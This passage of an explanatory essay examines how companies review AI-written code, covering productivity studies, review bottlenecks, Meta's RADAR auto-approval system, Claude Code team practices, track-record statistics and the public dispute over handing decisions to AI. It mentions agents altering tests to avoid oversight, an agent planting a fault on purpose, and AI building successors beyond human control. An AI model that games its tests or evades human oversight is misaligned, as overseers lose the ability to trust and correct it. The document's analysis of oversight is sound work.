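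The size of the effects is less certain than the decimal places imply. The August version, which used 718 companies and data up to March, estimated that pull requests rose 23 percent and found no significant rise in resolved issues. The agents and the way companies use them may have improved between the two versions, but the estimates will probably change again.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much steeper drop in AI-related gains between writing code and releasing software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and could see many of these developers' AI use in Microsoft's records. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, they wrote 741 percent more lines of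 code and opened 65 percent more pull requests, but published only 20 percent more releases, the packaged versions that people install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort combine at each stage, from lines of code up to releases. The model depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If the elasticity is very high, extra code can replace human effort almost completely. If it is zero, extra code without more human effort is as useless as extra left shoes without right ones. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero.

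For a single stage where code A and human effort H matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

with A, H and output all starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Tripling it raises output by 24 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. Doubling the code and the human effort together doubles the output. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, but the ceiling exists whenever the elasticity is below one.

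Review is only part of the human effort in this model, which also includes testing the software, deciding what to build and judging whether it is ready. If agents write longer code for the same job, part of the estimated human bottleneck may also come from the extra length. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents cannot publish a release themselves. The GitHub results therefore show that people limit the gains from AI, but the evidence that reviewing in particular limits them comes mainly from Chen and Stratton.

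### Whether review holds or becomes a formality

Two days before he wrote about the Harvard paper, Woodruff published an essay arguing that when output triples, review becomes either the whole job or a "rubber stamp", and that for most teams it becomes the latter. He based this on teams he had seen and on studies by vendors. He changed his mind because of the November results, and now thinks that review is slower but still working, and that the danger is the pressure to speed it up.

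Several of Chen and Stratton's results support Woodruff. Reviewers took longer to approve changes and wrote more comments, the opposite of what would be expected if they had given up. Chen and Stratton also estimate that companies shifted labour from coding, which fell by 22.7 percent, to reviewing, which rose by 43.4 percent. Lines of code rose by 44 percent, so the effort spent reviewing each line hardly changed. Woodruff suggests that companies read code more carefully than before, but on these figures they only roughly kept pace with the increase.

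Reviewers may not be able to keep pace for much longer. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and reviewers at Microsoft gave deeper feedback on files they knew. A company can hire more engineers faster than those engineers can gain years of experience with its software. Of the companies studied, 79.1 percent had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing.

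The evidence for rubber-stamp reviews comes from open-source projects. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But they changed in much the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the decline to a wider trend in software development. AI could still contribute to that trend, because developers can use chatbots to write code even in projects where no agent opens pull requests.

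*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) looked at what got past reviewers by tracing 6,774 accepted pull requests from five coding agents, and 5,044 from people in the same projects, to see which later needed a fix. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. Agents wrote most of the fixes, so the repairs may have taken people little effort.

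If agents submit more flawed changes and reviewers catch the same share as before, more flaws get through. An increase in fixes therefore does not prove that reviewers became careless. Agents and people may also take on different kinds of work in the same project.

Both accounts may be right, but about different places. A company that pays for an analytics service probably manages its engineers more closely than most, and it can order them to spend more time reviewing. An open-source project relies on volunteers, who may respond to a large increase in changes by skimming them or leaving. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed agent-written changes had become much rarer even in open-source projects, though a recorded review could still be a quick one.

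The unchanged number of bug reports is the best evidence that review is keeping up, but it leaves a lot out. People can only report bugs they have noticed. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and the PHP flaws for more than a decade, so a dangerous flaw that an agent wrote in the spring of 2026 could easily be missing from data that end in August. The count also ignores severity, since a misaligned button and a leak of customer passwords each count as one report. If engineers ask an agent to fix a bug on the spot and never file a report, the count falls even though the software is no better.

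A bug count doesn't show whether anyone still understands the code, and Google values that understanding more than catching bugs. Woodruff also points out that the paper has no data on outages. But one of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said that AI-generated code had caused outages, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

The pressure to speed up review will probably grow. Chen and Stratton used their model of software production to simulate the next five years. If reviewing continues at its present pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Five-year projections are uncertain in a field that changes this quickly, but a manager who sees these has a strong reason to ask for faster reviews.

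Engineers could meet that demand by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by approving changes they have barely read. Woodruff notes that a dashboard of approval times would look the same in both cases.

### Why people find AI-written code hard to review

Reviewers may also approve a change because they wrongly believe they understand it. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI removes a safeguard built into manual programming. Engineers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably not work. They can skip that step when they accept an agent's change, because it already works well enough to pass the tests.

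A reviewer can ask a human author why he wrote the code that way. If an AI agent wrote it, the reviewer can still ask, but the agent's explanation, like its code, may look plausible and be wrong.

She therefore has to judge her own understanding, and psychologists have found that people believe they understand how things work much better than they do. Spinellis describes an experiment on this with students and everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers. This overconfidence is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and reviewing code depends heavily on explanations, such as why one part of a program has to run before another. A reviewer of the calendar program could read a function that converts times, find each line reasonable, and approve it without being able to say what happens in the repeated hour.

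Reviewing is also harder when faulty code looks polished. A language model produces likely continuations of the preceding text, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. When a person writes a confused function, the names and layout are often confused too, and an experienced reviewer slows down. A model's faulty code may lack this warning sign. People also make tidy mistakes, such as the line missing from OpenSSL.

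Spinellis also points to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, or to overlook something the machine left out, such as a test. Omissions are particularly worrying in code review, because people who rely on an AI reviewer to notice them may be relying on it where it is weakest. In Song's experiment, AI reviewers also failed to notice most of the missing functions.

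Reviewers' attention also tends to drop as errors become rare, just as skilled data-entry workers stop watching routine outcomes closely. A reviewer who reads ten changes a day meets a flaw every day, on average, if 10 percent of them are flawed. If 1 percent are flawed, she meets one every two working weeks, and if 0.1 percent are, one every twenty weeks. She would find it hard to read each of the 999 sound changes in between as if it might be the flawed one.

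A drop in reviewers' attention can cancel out much of the benefit of a better author. Suppose the team from the first example gets an agent that triples its output and cuts the error rate from 10 to 2 percent. Its reviewers still read every change, but they have grown used to good work and catch only 30 percent of the flaws instead of 60. Of 300 changes a week, 6 are flawed and 4.2 get through, slightly more than the 4 before.

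Spinellis argues from general findings in psychology rather than experiments with code reviewers. Awan tested one part of this argument, the theory that people become complacent when they work with automation, and found little support for it. Developers in projects with agents put as much effort into coding as before and slightly more into testing, and their reviews declined no more steeply than elsewhere. The one large effect was that descriptions of changes became 76.8 percent longer, which helps reviewers only if the descriptions don't oversell the work.

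Awan's measures cover how developers behave, such as how fast and how detailed their reviews are, but not how many flaws they catch. The measures therefore cannot rule out that people trust AI-written code too much when they review it. Testing that would take an experiment with known flaws, like the one Edmundson and colleagues ran in 2013, using code that reviewers believe was written by an AI or by a colleague.

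### What engineers say about their own reviews

For now, surveys offer some evidence of how well reviewers think they understand AI-written code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded.

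*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 percent of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said that pull requests had grown larger. Thirty-eight percent said that reviews had slowed since their organisation adopted AI, while 25 percent said they had sped up, which is consistent with Chen and Stratton's logs.

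The respondents reported that reviewers still read AI-written code but often don't fully understand it. Eighty-two percent said developers manually review most or all of it before accepting it. Only 26 percent were very confident they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. Fifty-eight percent said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. If Spinellis is right about how people judge their own understanding, these answers may overstate how well the respondents understand the code.

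The headline result was that 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. This check is weaker than it looks, because an agent reviewing its own code tends to miss what it missed the first time. But 82 percent of all respondents reported manual review, so most of these organisations must also have people reading the code.

Respondents disagreed about who is responsible when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system accepts it. Forty-eight percent said the person who requested the change was accountable for how it behaved in use, 14 percent said the person who approved it, and 38 percent chose neither. No one has a strong reason to read a change closely if people don't agree on who is accountable for it.

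Few organisations would notice if their reviews got worse. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users, while 30 percent said it tracks how many tokens its AI tools consume. The respondents may not represent the industry, and managers may not know what reviewers read. Still, a company that counts tokens but not escaped defects cannot tell whether its slow reviews are thorough or superficial.

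### The same strain at a preprint server

Software companies can at least move engineers from writing code to reviewing it. Scientists share much of their new work through arXiv, a free online server for papers that have not yet been through a journal's peer review. Its moderators screen submissions before they appear but do not check each result. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv wrote that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

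On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Such a limit protects moderators' time without requiring them to read faster. It is also crude, because it applies to a researcher's third paper in a month however good the paper is.

Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The cap may have prevented a larger increase, but it limits only how much each person submits. If AI lets many more people write one or two papers a month, the moderators' work can keep growing even if everyone stays within the limit.

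## When checking can be reduced

People who can't read everything an agent produces have to choose what to skip. One argument is that they might be able to skip nearly all of it once the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do, because checking would then waste time and could turn right answers into wrong ones.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 changes, of which 5 are flawed. Its reviewer finds and fixes 60 percent of the flaws, but she also breaks 2 percent of the good changes by insisting on mistaken corrections. She therefore repairs 3 changes and breaks about 20. If a broken change does as much harm as a flaw, the company would be better off without her review, even if she worked for free. Yet she isn't a bad reviewer, since she leaves 98 percent of the good changes alone.

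### The costs and benefits of one check

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on more than who is more reliable. It pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

As before, p is the chance of a flaw and d is the detection rate. L is the loss from a missed flaw, c is the cost of the check, f is the chance that the check spoils good work, and M is the loss when it does. The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the average loss from work it spoils.

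Suppose 5 percent of an agent's changes are flawed, and a reviewer finds 60 percent of the flaws. A flaw costs $10,000, a review costs $100, and the reviewer spoils 2 percent of good changes, each at a cost of $1,000. On average, reviewing a change saves $300 and costs $119. The table shows what happens when p or L changes.

| | Chance of a flaw | Loss from a flaw | Check saves | Check costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
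| Original agent | 5% | $10,000 | $300 | $119 |
| More reliable successor | 0.5% | $10,000 | $30 | $120 |
| Successor with more freedom to act | 0.5% | $100,000 | $300 | $120 |
| Original agent, errors easy to undo | 5% | $1,000 | $30 | $119 |

Checking the successor no longer saves money unless a flaw would cost more than about $40,000. Greater reliability is therefore a reason to check less, but greater autonomy is a reason to check more because it raises L. An agent that releases changes to the calendar program and edits customers' records can do a great deal of harm before someone notices, while one that only proposes changes can do little. Companies tend to respond to greater reliability by giving agents more freedom, so the two effects can cancel out, as in the table's third row.

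The last row shows another way to reduce checking. A company that can undo a mistake within minutes loses less from each one, so it can accept more of them. This works for mistakes that can be fully reversed, such as a misplaced button, but not for leaked passwords.

*I still care about the code* (2025), an article by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, assesses AI-written code by three similar factors: the impact of something going wrong, its probability, and how likely the developer is to catch it. It suggests that developers imagine being on call for the application and ask when they would be happy to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. The technologist still cares most about the code where the impact is high and problems are hard to detect.

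That is consistent with the rule. A low detection rate makes a check less worthwhile, but the rule only compares doing the check with skipping it. If a flaw would be disastrous and the available check would probably miss it, skipping the check may save money but doesn't make the work any safer. The company then needs a better check, or it should not give the agent that job.

### When people overrule a machine

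*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on what happens when people can overrule an AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

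Compared with using the AI alone, combining its judgment with people's lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Here people and the AI evidently made different mistakes, and people could often tell which answer to trust.

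Whether a checker should be able to overrule the author depends on who is right when they disagree and she gets her way, not on her overall accuracy. Even a weak checker can be right in those cases if she objects only when she has good evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail.

Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so they are best read as evidence about older systems. But the same thing can happen with newer models. In the 2026 experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke thirteen.

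A large medical trial had a better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden, randomly assigned to one of two methods of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

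Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, according to the medical news service ecancer. The hospitals saved this work by removing a second reading where it was least likely to find anything, which is consistent with the decision rule.

The detection rates may overstate the benefit to patients, because some of the extra cancers might have gone years without causing trouble. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, a more direct measure of what screening missed, were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be chance. The trial supports replacing some human checks with AI, but it had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves the AI's results or makes them worse.

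### Graded review at Meta

Meta sorts changes to its software by risk in a similar way. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, the average human-submitted change doubled in length, and a shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR that approves some changes without human review and sends the rest to people.

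An AI-written change must pass three stages. RADAR first applies fixed rules, which exclude open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product. Changes from trusted sources pass if they are among the safest half, and most others pass only if they are among the safest fifth. Finally, a language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person. After approval, RADAR waits for a set period during which someone can still reject the change.

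Meta decides which sources of code changes to trust based on their records. One of its agents follows "runbooks", which are standing instructions for a single type of job. To qualify for less checking, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and engineers must have rejected few of its changes and undone few after release. Two runbooks that make the same kind of change can therefore be treated differently. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Runbooks with "test" in their names don't qualify, so that agents cannot alter the tests without human oversight.

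Human engineers can use RADAR too, but by default only the safest 5 percent of their changes qualify. An agent with a good record at a narrow job therefore gets more freedom than an engineer whose work varies. Programs that apply a fixed rule without a language model get the most freedom, because their changes skip the language model's review once someone has approved the rule.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. They also spent 35 percent less time in review than changes that people reviewed.

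Much of the difference in incidents probably comes from how RADAR selects changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the statistical model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that would cause incidents. The unflagged 90 percent would then cause the other 40 percent of incidents, so an unflagged change would be about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, before anyone had reviewed either. The low incident rate is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes. Meta would have to assign similar changes at random to RADAR or to human reviewers to find out what it loses by not having people read them, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it did not.

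Two other findings are more relevant to that question. When Meta widened the limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, incidents and reverts did not become noticeably more common, though the paper reports no statistical test. Experts also examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, d was close to zero for those flaws, and a human check would have been wasted. But the experts made these judgements afterwards, inside the company that built the system.

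Adams and colleagues also considered what engineers fail to learn when they read less of each other's code. They think this loss is acceptable so far because RADAR's changes are unlike the ones people usually review, though they think that may change as RADAR takes on more.

### Teams that no longer read every line

Anthropic's Claude Code team also assigns human reviewers by risk, as Wang (2026) describes in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Pull requests first go through automatic tests and two AI reviews. A classifier then decides whether each one needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. New features go to Anthropic's own staff before other users, and the team can switch them off quickly, which lowers L. The team aims for most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, without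 any rise in reverts or incidents.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that had to be reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by 40 percent, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. Revert counts also exclude flaws that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. AI review also takes resources. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

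Addy Osmani, a co-author of that account, used to advise programmers to review every line of AI-written code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) now argues that every change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to release it, but that an agent can do the review. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change.

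Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described the move away from reading code as a series of steps in July 2026. rentierdigital.xyz's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* summarises them:

- Step 0: AI touches nothing important.
- Step 1: An engineer works alongside one agent and makes every decision.
- Step 2: The engineer runs five to ten agents in parallel.
- Step 3: Agents review each other's work, and the engineer deals with exceptions.
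- Step 4: The engineer sets goals for a thousand or more agents and looks at results instead of diffs.

In Cherny's account, teams at step 3 stop asking whether someone read the code and start asking what information the model was missing. He placed Anthropic at this step and said he had just reached step 4 himself. He advised others to build trust in their automatic checks before moving up. The approach depends on mistakes showing up in the results, which is doubtful when the specification leaves out something important.

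The programmer Aaron Stannard gives a more detailed example of unread code in *Software 2.0*. The program ShellSyntaxTree breaks computer commands into their parts, and his AI assistant Netclaw uses it to decide whether a command matches one the user has already approved. Thousands of installations depend on ShellSyntaxTree, and Stannard rarely reads its code. He once left an agent working on it unattended for about two and a half days.

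Stannard names three conditions that make this possible. First, ShellSyntaxTree has a narrow job. It identifies the parts of a command without checking whether the command is safe, and it rejects commands too complex to analyse. Second, it is quick to verify, since he can run thousands of example commands through it in under a minute. Third, he learns about failures quickly because he also runs Netclaw, and he adds every new failure to the tests.

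In the rule's terms, the tests lower p before Stannard would look at anything, and his d would be low because he doesn't know the command languages well. He writes that his reading would add almost nothing. But L is not small, because a mistake could let Netclaw run a command the user never approved. The examples for one of the two languages are commands that agents actually issued, so they test ordinary use well but are a weaker test of commands an attacker has built to confuse the program.

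He doesn't recommend the practice widely. He writes that most software doesn't meet his conditions, particularly applications that handle users' data and connect to other systems, and that people should read most AI-written code to understand what it does. Even for ShellSyntaxTree, he reads the guide for other programmers and checks whether Netclaw asks for approvals it shouldn't need.

### What a clean record can prove

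Meta's runbooks and Stannard's parser both earned trust through their records. How much a clean record proves depends first on its length. If an agent fails with probability p each time, it will get through n jobs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule:

95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that has completed 300 jobs without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 percent, which is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. A single failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent.

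Combined with the decision rule, this shows how long a record a company needs before it stops checking. In the first example, checks cost more than they save once p falls below about 2 percent, so 150 clean changes are enough. If a flaw would cost $1 million instead of $10,000, p has to be below 0.02 percent, and the company needs about 15,000 clean changes. The number of clean changes needed grows in proportion to the cost of a flaw. If a runbook makes 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident, the company can conclude only that its incident rate is probably below 0.5 percent. At 2,000 changes a day, the company can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.0025 percent. For very rare disasters, nobody can run enough trials, as Butler and Finelli argued about life-critical software.

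The calculation counts only failures that someone would notice. If people notice 60 percent of them, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.6 × n), or 5/n. A clean record of a few months is very weak evidence against a flaw like Heartbleed, which stayed hidden for two years.

Relying on a track record also assumes that future jobs resemble past ones. A model's record doesn't apply to its successor, even if both have the same product name. A record on small repairs doesn't carry over to large redesigns, and a record earned with a human approver doesn't carry over to work without one, since the approver may have quietly fixed the failures. No number of clean trials at low stakes can rule out a hidden aim like that of Carl, who planted his fault on purpose.

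Records also go out of date when checking stops, because nobody is counting the flaws. A company can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of changes. If a review costs $100, checking one change in twenty costs an average of $5 per change and would reveal a sharp rise in the failure rate fairly soon. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the changes that look risky would reveal little about the rest.

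### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand over much larger decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to keep control. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

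Mills cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that people will want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

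Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Critics told Mills that giving up some decisions would put people on a slippery slope to giving up free will.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei accused the Axios report of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, and he sees large benefits in letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human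 control and agency" without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

The decision rule partly supports the comparison with cars. Cars make millions of similar trips, people agree on what a crash is, and one crash does limited damage. A self-driving system can therefore build up a record long enough to justify removing the driver. But governing a society offers few comparable trials, and people disagree about which outcomes count as failures. The loss, L, may also include the power to reverse the decision, which makes L almost impossible to estimate.

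Amodei's main objection to AI government is that faster or better decisions would not justify giving up self-determination, which he compared to old arguments about autocracy. If he is right, even a perfect record would not be enough. On a smaller scale, Google similarly requires the code owner's approval even for a change that works.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Altman also called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents that do more and more work without supervision. The harder cases are tasks that could gradually give AI a form of control. Amodei gives the example of AI that builds its successors with too little human supervision, which he says could advance faster than people can control. Anthropic's engineers already merge some AI-written changes that no person has approved, so the company will have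 to decide how much of that work people still need to understand.
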